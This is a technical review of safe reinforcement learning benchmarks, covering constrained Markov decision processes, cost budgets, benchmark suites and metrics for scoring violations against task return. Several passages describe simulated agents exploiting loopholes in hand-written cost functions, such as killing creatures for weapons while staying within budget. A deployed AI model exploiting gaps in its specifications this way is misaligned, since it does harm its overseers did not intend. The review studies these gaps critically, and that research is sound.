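# Safety Violations and Task Performance in Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks as Environments Grow Larger and Harder

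## Reward, cost and the constrained learning problem

Safe reinforcement learning trains a system to do a task while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit. Researchers mostly develop its methods in simulation, where a robot can crash repeatedly without damage. To compare methods, they report how well the trained system does the task and how much harm it does in the process. Many of the simulated environments are small and simple, but the intended uses, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and power grids, are large and complex. A comparison is therefore much more useful if a method that does little harm in a small environment also does little in a large one, and if the reader can tell how much task performance the method gave up to limit harm.

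### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as sensor readings or a camera image, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. In current work, the policy is usually a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions, so the same agent may act differently in the same situation. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward from that run. During training, the agent runs many episodes, and the network is adjusted along the way to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

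*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides a simple example, using grids of at most ten by ten cells. In the standard set-up, the agent moves left, right, up or down, losing 1 point of reward at every step and gaining 50 for entering the goal cell. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in twelve steps gets a return of 38, whether or not it knocks over a vase on the way, unless the reward function accounts for vases.

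An agent that learns by trial and error also has to make mistakes. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a test suite, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts, with people working nearby. The flailing does no damage in a simulator but might on a real factory floor.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a set-up is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. The usual reference for it is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking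 Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this kind of constrained learning as the common formalism for research on safe exploration.

Cost is a number that the environment reports at each step, separately from the reward, and it is above zero when something unsafe happens. In the experiments of Ray and colleagues it was 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, whatever the source of the danger. The episodic cost, which is the sum of the costs in one episode, was therefore a count of unsafe steps. The limit on it is the cost budget, $d$. The learning problem is then

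$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. In words: among all policies whose average episodic cost is at most $d$, find the one with the highest average return. A policy over budget is out of the running, however much reward it collects. Ray and colleagues set $d$ at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows one unsafe step in forty. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, still used a budget of 25 seven years later.

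The constraint applies to an average, and this is easy to forget. A policy with no unsafe steps in three episodes out of four and 100 of them in the fourth has an average episodic cost of 25 and counts as safe. (Other kinds of constraint, on single steps or on the probability of a bad episode, exist too.)

Papers also differ in whether they discount rewards and costs when adding them up. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines return and cost with a discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes each later step count a little less. Ray and colleagues use plain sums, as does Gronauer (2022) in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*. With a factor of 0.99, an agent that acts unsafely on every fourth step of a 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of about 25 but a plain cost of 250, so budgets from different papers may not be directly comparable. The formal definition in CRAX uses discounting,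 but Tomilin and colleagues score the trained policies on plain sums over 128 test episodes, so their budget of 25 refers to the undiscounted cost of an episode.

### Three routes to a goal

Suppose a delivery robot has three ways across a factory floor, with made-up numbers:

| Route | Return | Episodic cost |
|---|---|---|
| Through the machinery | 30 | 60 |
| Along the wall | 22 | 20 |
| Around the outside | 12 | 0 |

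With a budget of 25, the best single route is the one along the wall. With a budget of 60 or more, it is the one through the machinery. Below 20, only the outside route is within budget. The best return within budget ranges from 12 to 30 even though the robot, the floor and the hazards are the same in every case, so a return figure means very little without the budget.

The robot can do slightly better than 22 by mixing the two routes. If it goes through the machinery in one episode out of eight and along the wall in the other seven, its average cost is exactly 25 and its average return is 23. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, works through a two-state example in which a policy with some randomness likewise beats every policy without it. In an ordinary Markov decision process, there is always a policy without randomness that is optimal from every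 starting state. Under a constraint, the best policy may need randomness and may also depend on the mix of starting states. In the post's example, the right amount of randomness depends on how often episodes begin in the state where reward and safety conflict. Random policies still have drawbacks, because one delivery in eight incurs a cost of 60 and a random choice is hard to explain to people near the machinery.

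A robot trained on reward alone would go through the machinery every time, which gives an unconstrained baseline with a return of 30 and a cost of 60. Ray and colleagues trained such baselines partly to show that their environments were not trivially safe, meaning that a robot which does the task well does not automatically behave safely. If the baseline is already within budget, the environment cannot distinguish safe methods from ordinary ones. The baseline also gives a scale for return. The wall route earns 22/30, or 73%, of what the robot could collect without the constraint. Gronauer used a reward-only learner to estimate this upper bound on the achievable return. If the learner is bad at the task, the estimate is too low and understates how much return is lost by satisfying the constraint.

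### Why cost stays apart from reward

The obvious alternative to a constraint is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens, so that any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. OpenAI illustrates the problem with this approach using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable even after the fines. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

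The three routes show why the fine is hard to set by hand. If each route's score is its return minus $w$ times its cost, the machinery route scores best when $w$ is below 0.2, the wall route when $w$ is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the outside route when $w$ is above 0.5. Someone with a budget of 25 who wants the best single route therefore needs a $w$ between 0.2 and 0.5. That range can be calculated from the table, but in a real task nobody has the table before training.

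The first of the two objections that Ray and colleagues raised in 2019 is that a designer cannot check, before running the algorithm, which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may fail to learn anything if it is too severe. The second failure probably happens because an untrained robot hits things often and rarely reaches the goal, so standing still quickly becomes the best-scoring behaviour.

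Their other objection is that a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not limit the harm done during training, which matters if the robot learns on real hardware. They cited three papers from 2017 and 2018 in which these problems had arisen in practice. This objection seems weaker as a case for constraints specifically, because setting a budget does not keep an agent within it during training either. As Ray and colleagues acknowledge, that requires an algorithm that enforces the budget. Gronauer, for example, uses a budget but ignores all costs before the end of training, reasoning that the agent is still in a simulator until then.

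Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument to deep learning in general. In one of their examples, a network had to be trained with at least half of its parameters at zero. Finding a suitable penalty by repeatedly halving the search interval took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can need only one. They add that a penalty weight has no meaning by itself. If all the rewards on the factory floor were multiplied by ten, the useful range for $w$ would move to between 2 and 5, but the budget of 25 unsafe steps would not change. Their point about accountability also applies directly to benchmark papers. Raising a budget visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning.

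Sometimes no penalty weight works. If the wall route returned 16 instead of 22, it would still be the best single route within a budget of 25, but no weight would select it, because the machinery route wins below 0.3 and the outside route wins above it. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this can happen with a one-variable problem whose answer lies in the middle of the range, but where every penalty pushes the solution to one end or the other. Mixing the machinery and outside routes would yield an average return of 19.5 within the same budget, so on the factory floor the failure matters only if the operator insists on one predictable route, as many would.

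The original routes pose a difficulty for Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to state exactly when the hypothesis holds. Ray and colleagues rely on the same idea, since if a reward function can express any goal, a cost function can presumably express a very wide range of prohibitions. At $w = 0.2$, however, the machinery and wall routes have the same combined score, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures far over budget. A learner that maximises this score has no reason to settle on the one-in-eight mixture that the constrained problem requires. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* concludes from such ties that even the theoretically correct weight, held fixed, does not solve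 the constrained problem.

A more practical criticism is that separating cost from reward only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and an agent can stay within budget while doing harm that the function does not count. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs, and that prohibitions should carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, though they offer it as a conjecture. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a budget of zero or less can ruin the return. Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty may be the better tool when safety is a mild preference rather than a hard limit.

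### The test suites

Seven suites of environments supply most of the material for comparisons of this kind:

- AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), by Leike and colleagues, is a set of small two-dimensional grids that each illustrate one safety problem.
- Safety Gym (2019), by Ray and colleagues, has 18 constrained environments in which a simulated robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards.
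- Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022), by Gronauer, has 16 environments for a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant", and runs on a free physics engine.
- Safety-Gymnasium (2023), by Ji and colleagues, succeeds Safety Gym and adds robots, camera-based tasks and tasks for several agents at once.
- HASARD (2025), by Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, has six first-person 3D environments on the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent learns from images.
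- SafeOR-Gym (2025), by Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, has nine industrial planning problems, among them production scheduling, power generation and supply chains.
- CRAX (2026), by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, has eight robot tasks and runs the simulation on graphics processors to speed up training.

In AI Safety Gridworlds, the oldest of these suites, each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted. This function differs from the reward in half of the eight problems. Only one environment, in which a robot must cross an island without touching water, gives the agent a separate safety signal, which is its distance to the nearest water cell. From Safety Gym onwards, the suites provide an explicit cost that the learning algorithm can use.

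The later suites also make their tasks harder in different ways. Safety Gym adds more hazards at each difficulty level. HASARD adds new mechanics, such as decoy items and acid pits in a task about carrying weapons. In CRAX, each task has one main setting that tightens from level to level, such as the number of legs a six-legged robot must keep off the ground. "Level 2" therefore has no common meaning across suites, and neither do task names. CRAX's version of Point Goal, a task inherited from the Safety Gym line, is deliberately harder, with more goals and denser hazards inside a walled arena. According to the CRAX paper, scores on it are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium figures.

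## Choosing what counts as a violation and how much is allowed

Researchers have to write a cost function and pick a budget before they can compare violations. Either choice can reverse a comparison, so two papers may rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

### The form of the cost

The simplest cost is a fixed charge for every unsafe step. In CRAX's Velocity task, a robot runs forward under a speed limit $\tau$, and Tomilin and colleagues by default charge

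$$c_t = w\,\mathbf{1}[v_t > \tau]$$

where $v_t$ is the speed at step $t$, $w$ is a weight, and the bracketed term is 1 above the limit and 0 otherwise. Exceeding the limit slightly costs as much as exceeding it by a lot. CRAX also offers a "hinge" version, $c_t = w\max(0, v_t - \tau)$, which stays at zero up to the limit and then grows with the excess speed.

The two versions can rank policies in opposite orders. Take the four-legged Ant at the hardest level, where the limit is 1.31 metres per second, half of what an unconstrained Ant reaches. Suppose that $w$ is 1 and that one policy drifts 0.1 m/s over the limit for 200 steps, while another sprints at 1.3 m/s over it for 24 steps (the policies are made up):

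| Policy | Cost with a fixed charge | Cost with the hinge |
|---|---|---|
| Long drift | 200 | 20 |
| Short sprint | 24 | 31.2 |

With a budget of 25, only the sprint is safe under the fixed charge and only the drift is safe under the hinge. A different $w$ could change which behaviors pass, but not their ranking. The hinge describes the harm better if faster collisions do more damage, while the fixed charge is the better choice if the rule concerns time spent above the limit.

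CRAX's Pathway task has both a graded cost and a one-off charge. A two-legged walker crosses a path with hazard zones on it, and pays

$$c_t = \beta \sum_i \max_f \left[\max\left(0,\, 1 - \frac{d_f^{(i)}}{r_i}\right)\right]^2 + c_{\text{term}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{fell}]$$

where $d_f^{(i)}$ is the distance of foot $f$ from hazard $i$, $r_i$ is the hazard's radius, and $\beta$ is a weight. A foot at the edge of a zone costs nothing, a foot halfway in costs a quarter of $\beta$, and a foot at the centre costs all of it. The last term is a terminal cost for falling. It matters because a fall ends the episode. Without the charge, a walker that fell early would stop accumulating cost and could look safer than one that finished the path.

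Some cost functions also weigh different harms against each other. In HASARD's Detonator's Dilemma, the agent shoots explosive barrels among wandering neutral creatures. Tomilin and colleagues define the cost as the number of creatures killed plus 0.04 times the health the agent loses, so losing 25 points of health adds as much cost as killing one creature. Wounding a creature without killing it adds no cost. Some creatures also drop weapons that detonate barrels faster, and the HASARD paper mentions killing them for the weapons as a possible strategy. If the cost budget is above zero, an agent can kill some creatures this way and still count as safe.

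Such cases support the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues connect this objection to alignment research, which aims to make agents behave as their users intend. Much of that research tries to avoid hand-written specifications altogether, because they tend to omit some unsafe behaviours or accidentally encourage harmful ones. In the Safety Gym paper, Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn costs from people, and that dividing behaviour into "do"s and "don't"s gives a learning algorithm useful structure. An algorithm that exploits known structure searches a smaller set of solutions and so usually needs less data.

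The reply is reasonable, but it concerns how easily an agent could learn a cost function, and CRAX and HASARD still use formulas written by hand. In CRAX's Push task, for example, only the robot's contact with hazards adds to the cost, so the block it pushes can pass through them without penalty. Someone who cares mainly about the block would learn little from a low cost there. Watching recorded episodes for harm that the cost leaves out seems a necessary check on any such formula.

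### Limits on averages, bad episodes and single steps

A limit on average episodic cost is only one kind of constraint. Ray and colleagues list several others that fit the same framework. The differences show up clearly for the earlier example of a policy with 100 unsafe steps in every fourth episode and none in the others:

| Constraint | Example | Result for this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average episodic cost | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t] \le 25$ | Met, at exactly 25 |
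| Chance of a bad episode | $P(\sum_t c_t \ge 50) \le 0.1$ | Broken, at 0.25 |
| Average over the worst quarter of episodes | At most 50 | Broken, at 100 |
| Expected cost in every state | $\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[c(s,a)] \le 0.2$ for all $s$ | Depends on where the unsafe steps occur |
| No violations | $P(\text{some } c_t > 0) = 0$ | Broken |

Whether the robot meets the limit on every state depends on how the 100 unsafe steps are distributed. The expected cost in each state may be low if the steps are spread over many states, but it is close to 1 in a hazard where the robot stands for all 100 steps.

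Because costs are never negative, an average of zero means practically every episode has a cost of zero. The no-violation problem is therefore the ordinary constrained problem with $d = 0$, and existing algorithms can run on it unchanged.

Agents often do badly when no violations are allowed. HASARD includes versions of its tasks with a budget of zero, in which a violation either ends the episode or brings a severe penalty, such as dropping every weapon collected so far. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag, which combines the standard learning algorithm PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, on these versions at Level 1. On five of the six tasks, its return was between 0.01 and 1.15, compared with 7.5 to 42.4 under the ordinary budgets. The agents mostly learned to do nothing. On the sixth task, Precipice Plunge, where the agent climbs down into a cave, the return was higher under the zero budget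 (194) than under the ordinary one (147). This suggests that a stricter rule doesn't have to reduce return, at least where a careful route exists and the agent can find it.

### Training for no violations at all

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that researchers should work on the zero-budget problem directly. They accept positive budgets for things like wear or battery use, but say that where any cost means a crash, a positive budget is a training setting presented as a safety requirement. The amount of violation needed for learning to progress ranged from well below 1 in speed-limit and circling tasks to around 17 in the hardest navigation tasks.

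Their method responds to a weakness in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an older algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. When the policy is over budget, CPO takes steps that only reduce cost. With a budget of zero, the policy is over budget most of the time, so CPO rarely gets to work on the task. SB-TRPO asks less of each step:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\bigr)$$

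Here $J_c$ is the expected cost, $\pi_k$ is the current policy, $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost reachable in one step of the permitted size, and $\beta$ is a fraction the user chooses. If the current cost is 40 and one step could bring it down to 36, a $\beta$ of 0.75 requires a cost of 37 or less, and the update uses any remaining freedom to increase reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that this ideal update converges to the lowest possible cost and, with $\beta$ below 1, to the best return available at that cost. The neural-network version only approximates this update.

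They tested it on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks against ten existing methods with their budgets set to zero, using 20 million steps and five seeds per method. They measured the share of episodes without any violation, and a "safe reward" that counts the return of every violating episode as zero. They also reran four of the existing methods with a budget of 15. Two of the tasks show the pattern, with C-TRPO being a more recent relative of CPO:

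| Method | Car Circle: violation-free episodes | Car Circle: safe reward | Point Goal: violation-free episodes | Point Goal: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |
| CPO, budget 0 | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| CPO, budget 15 | 54% | 8.3 | 69% | 0.29 |
| C-TRPO, budget 0 | 97% | 0.54 | 88% | −2.2 |
| C-TRPO, budget 15 | 69% | 11 | 66% | 1.2 |

With a budget of zero, CPO and C-TRPO were safe largely because they did not do the task. Safe reward can be negative in Point Goal because the reward falls when the robot moves away from the goal. SB-TRPO was the only method with a positive safe reward on all seven tasks.

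Wagner and colleagues conclude from the reruns that a budget of 15 made the older methods much less safe on easy tasks, including Car Circle, without substantially improving reward. The claim about reward looks wrong for CPO and C-TRPO on Car Circle, where their safe reward rose from below 1 to 8.3 and 11. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a budget of 15 came close to SB-TRPO on both measures, so some of SB-TRPO's lead there probably comes from holding its competitors to a budget under which they perform badly.

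SB-TRPO did not eliminate violations either. About a third of its Point Goal episodes contained at least one, but its average cost on that task was 18, which would count as safe under the usual budget of 25.

### Survival instead of a budget

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reduce reward when a violation occurs instead of keeping a running total of cost. A violation of size $c$ gives a continuation factor $\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$, and training multiplies both the present reward and the weight of all later reward by $\alpha$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, one violation of size 1 reduces the weight of later reward to 82%, and ten reduce it to 14%. Formally, an imaginary process stops with probability $1 - \alpha$ at each step, and the constraint is that it survives to a randomly drawn time with at least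 a chosen probability.

The method suits limits where a violation means something is going wrong now, such as excessive torque in a joint, and where there is no allowance to use up. Milosevic and colleagues trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk within limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of its feet on the ground. They compared the survival method with Effort Weight Adaptation, a method for the same simulator that adjusts the penalty on effort during training. The best match with human walking was similar, at 62.9% of the gait cycle against 64.6%, but the survival method reached it after 21 million steps instead of 90 million. Because the results come from three seeds and the best of about 500 checkpoints, the exact difference in timing may be partly due to luck.

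Policies with the same survival probability can have very different average costs. Suppose one policy always accumulates a cost of 10, while another accumulates nothing in 13.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest. With $\lambda = 0.2$, both have a survival probability of about 0.135 at the end of the episode, but their average costs are 10 and 865. Milosevic and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. They also show that if accumulated cost follows an exponential distribution, an average cost of at most $d$ is equivalent to a survival probability of at least $1/(1 + \lambda d)$.

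The method discourages unsafe actions but does not rule them out, and its results on Safety-Gymnasium, which scores average cost, were mixed. The two survival algorithms greatly reduced cost overall compared with an unconstrained learner. On Car Button, however, one of them either missed the budget or lost most of its reward, depending on $\lambda$. On Point Goal, neither met the budget of 25 after 1 million steps. After 3 million, one averaged 23.3 with a spread of 11.4, so individual runs may well have exceeded the budget.

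### Setting the budget and testing whether it binds

Most comparisons still use an average budget, and the number often has little to do with any application. Ray and colleagues describe the threshold as a hyperparameter that a person selects. HASARD sets its default budgets from trial runs, to make them challenging while leaving some margin for error. CRAX uses a budget of 25 for every task, although its episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, that allows one unsafe step in 8 on the shortest task and one in 80 on the longest. Dividing the budget by the episode length quickly shows how strict it is, at least when each unsafe step adds a fixed cost.

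A budget also has to bind, meaning that the unconstrained baseline exceeds it. On two of CRAX's eight tasks at Level 1, unconstrained PPO was already under 25:

| Task, Level 1 | PPO return | PPO cost | PPOLag return | PPOLag cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid Height | 5,230 | 20.2 | 2,793 | 6.4 |
| Walker Pathway | 8,262 | 15.0 | 8,974 | 16.6 |

Every method in the comparison stays within budget on these tasks, so the tasks don't show which methods are safer. They also add 25 percentage points to each method's share of Level 1 tasks completed within budget. The budget does not bind on Walker Pathway at Level 2 either, where PPO's cost was 21.8.

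In Humanoid Height, PPOLag's return was only 53% of PPO's, even though PPOLag starts with no weight on cost and its episodic cost never exceeded the budget during training. One possible cause is that CRAX adjusts this weight against a per-step limit, which is 25 divided by the full episode length. A humanoid that falls early could exceed this limit while its episodic cost is still low. Another possible cause is chance variation between runs. In either case, the lower return would not be the result of keeping episodic cost within the budget.

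Whether a budget binds also depends on the learner. When Tomilin and colleagues trained SAC (soft actor-critic), another standard algorithm, on Humanoid Height without a constraint, it did exceed the budget of 25. One unconstrained learner staying within the budget is therefore weak evidence that a task is harmless. It is safer to run at least two different unconstrained learners, and to lower the budget or choose a harder level if both stay within it.

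### What happens when the budget moves

Even a budget that binds shows only one point on the trade-off between return and cost. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each, and lowering the budget from 25 to 15 cost substantially more return than raising it to 35 added. They describe and plot this difference but don't give numbers. HASARD, also by Tomilin and colleagues, tested PPOLag at Level 1 with one budget above the default and one below. Stricter budgets again lowered return, in some tasks out of proportion to the change in budget.

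This asymmetry is to be expected whenever an agent can choose at random between two policies at the start of each episode. Its average return and cost can then fall anywhere on the line between those of the two policies, so the curve of best return against budget can flatten but never steepen as the budget grows. The delivery robot's three routes, for example, have returns of 12, 22 and 30 at costs of 0, 20 and 60. If the robot can mix routes, its best average return is 19.5 with a budget of 15, 23 with a budget of 25, and 25 with a budget of 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 therefore loses 3.5 in return, while loosening it to 35 gains only 2.

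This holds for the best possible policies, but a learning algorithm may fall short of them by different amounts at different budgets. Both sweeps used a single algorithm on the easiest level. A method that leads at a budget of 25 could trail at 15, and a comparison at one budget would not show this.

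## Scoring return and violations together

Once the cost function and budget are fixed, each training run produces a return curve and a cost curve, and a results table can include only a few numbers from each. The protocol that Ray and colleagues proposed for Safety Gym is the usual starting point.

### The Safety Gym protocol

The protocol takes three numbers from each run: the average return at the end of training, $J_r$, the average episodic cost at the end of training, $J_c$, and the cost rate over the whole of training,

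$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{number of training steps}}$$

Two rules then rank the agents. First, any agent over budget is worse than every agent within it. Second, between two agents within budget that trained for equally long, one dominates the other if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and better on at least one. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, neither dominates.

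With a budget of 25, the first rule ranks a robot that stands still and earns no reward above one that does the task very well at a cost of 25.1. Ray and colleagues treat the budget as a saturation point, below which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. This makes sense when the budget comes from a real requirement, but it is harder to defend when someone picked 25 for convenience.

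Returns and costs differ in scale between environments, so the protocol normalises them before averaging:

$$\bar{J}_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^E}, \qquad \bar{M}_c = \frac{\max(0,\, J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\, J_c^E - d)}, \qquad \bar{\rho}_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E}$$

The values marked $E$ come from unconstrained PPO in the same environment, and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. If PPO has a cost of 225 and a constrained agent has a cost of 45, then with a budget of 25 the agent's normalised violation is 20/200, or 0.1. Averaged over all 18 environments and three seeds, the scores were:

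| Method | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier to standard algorithms. Ray and colleagues count a violation "within noise of zero" as safe, so both methods rank above CPO, even though CPO has a much higher return. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

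The maximum in the violation formula is useful when averaging because it prevents an agent from offsetting an overshoot in one environment by staying far under budget in another. However, on CRAX's Humanoid Height at Level 1, unconstrained PPO is already within budget, so the denominator falls to $10^{-6}$ and an agent with a cost of 26 would score a violation of one million. The formula therefore only works where unconstrained PPO clearly exceeds the budget.

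Readers also can't tell from return divided by PPO's return how good a safe policy could have been. Ramanujam and colleagues have a better reference point in SafeOR-Gym, because an optimisation solver, which robot simulators lack, can compute the best return for their deterministic planning problems with every constraint enforced. They count a problem as solved reasonably well if an algorithm comes within 35% of that return at a cost below 25.

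### What cost rate counts and what it hides

Ray and colleagues expected the choice of cost rate to be controversial, and defended it mainly by arguing that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. Unlike a total, the rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, and it is easy to check against the budget. If episodes last $T$ steps, the average cost of a training episode was within the budget $d$ when $\rho_c T \le d$. For 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, this means a cost rate of at most 0.025.

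The correction for length is imperfect, as they acknowledge. Suppose an agent acts unsafely on one step in ten for the first million steps and on one in a hundred afterwards. If training stops after 2 million steps, the cost rate is 0.055, from 110,000 unsafe steps. If it continues to 10 million, the rate is 0.019, from 190,000 unsafe steps. The longer run looks almost three times as safe, even though it contains 80,000 more unsafe steps.

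Cost rate also includes costs below the budget. Ray and colleagues justify this by saying that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. That is reasonable for a robot learning on real hardware, but it fits badly with their view that cost below the budget hardly matters. Anyone who accepts the saturation argument should probably count only cost above the budget.

Cost rate hides swings, and this weakness has prompted most of the later measures. A run whose cost repeatedly spikes and falls can have the same rate as a steady one, and Ray and colleagues agree that the unstable run is clearly worse. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes such swings as a known problem of methods with a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier reacts late, so the policy is unsafe while the multiplier is small and too cautious once it has grown. The paper adds three measures to capture this: violation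 frequency (how often the policy breaks the constraint during training), time to safety (how quickly it gets back within budget) and reward preservation (how much reward it keeps while recovering).

### Telling apart runs with equal cost

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues measure only the excess over the budget. Their cumulative violation is

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\bigl(\hat{C}(t) - d,\, 0\bigr)\, dt$$

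where $\hat{C}(t)$ is the average episodic cost after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the average overshoot during training was half the budget. They pair it with reward efficiency, which is high when a method learns the task early:

$$\text{RewEff} = \frac{R_{\text{avg}}}{R_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the method's return averaged over all of training, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the best final return among the constrained methods in the comparison. Adding a constrained method that raises $R_{\text{best}}$ therefore lowers every other method's efficiency.

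The two measures revealed a trade-off that was not visible in final scores. At Level 1, P3O, which raises a penalty on cost when the policy is over budget, had the highest average efficiency of the four methods compared, at 0.59. It also had the highest cumulative violation on all but one task. On Humanoid Velocity, its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself, although its final cost of 19.3 was within budget.

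Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, look at how unsafe steps follow one another. They give the example of two paths into a forbidden zone with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. In their view, the longer stay does more harm and also teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies. Their measure is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC:

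$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{\ell_\tau}, \qquad \text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\text{MCC}_D\right]$$

To calculate EMCC, one takes each episode $\tau$ in a batch $D$ of training data and divides its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $m_\tau$, by its length, $\ell_\tau$. A batch's score is the largest of these ratios, and EMCC is the average score over batches. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training, so that safe behaviour late in training cannot hide unsafe behaviour early on. They can also average over only the worst-scoring fraction of batches.

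Other measures count bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a study of simulated driving, use

$$\text{violation rate} = \Pr(C > d), \qquad \text{catastrophe rate} = \Pr(C > 4d)$$

where $C$ is the cost of a single episode. They calculate both from test episodes after training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead counts the share of training episodes that break the constraint, and adds a violation magnitude, the average excess over the budget in those episodes.

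Three made-up training runs show how these measures differ. Each has 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, collected in batches of ten, with a cost of 1 per unsafe step and a budget of 25. In the steady run, every episode has 25 unsafe steps, never two in a row. In the swinging run, four batches have no unsafe steps, then every episode in the fifth has 125 in a row, and this pattern repeats until training ends. The mixed run has the same bad episodes as the swinging run, but spread out, two to a batch.

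| Measure, over training | Steady | Swinging | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average episodic cost | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Cumulative violation | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Violation rate | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe rate | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| EMCC | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| EMCC, worst fifth of batches | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Cost rate is the same for all three runs. Cumulative violation detects the swinging run but not the mixed one, because it is computed from batch averages and every mixed batch averages exactly 25. The final episodic cost of the swinging run is either 0 or 125, depending on when training stops.

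EMCC scores the mixed run as five times worse than the swinging run, even though both contain the same 200 bad episodes, because it keeps only the worst episode of each batch and the mixed run has a bad one in every batch. Averaging over the worst fifth of batches removes the difference here. Batch size could also matter in real comparisons. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected at least ten episodes per round of training, while the three methods based on SAC collected one. If each round counts as a batch, the first two had at least ten chances per batch to produce a long unsafe streak, which would raise their EMCC for the same behaviour.

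Catastrophe rate and average cost also constrain each other. If more than a quarter of episodes cost over $4d$, the average is over $d$ regardless of the others, so a policy within budget always has a catastrophe rate below 25%. On the hardest of three traffic settings, Tetteh and Fleming report a catastrophe rate of 31.6% for PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25, so the policies must have been over budget on average. A version with an extra reward from an image-recognition model had a rate of 19.4%, though part of this improvement may come from cars driving less.

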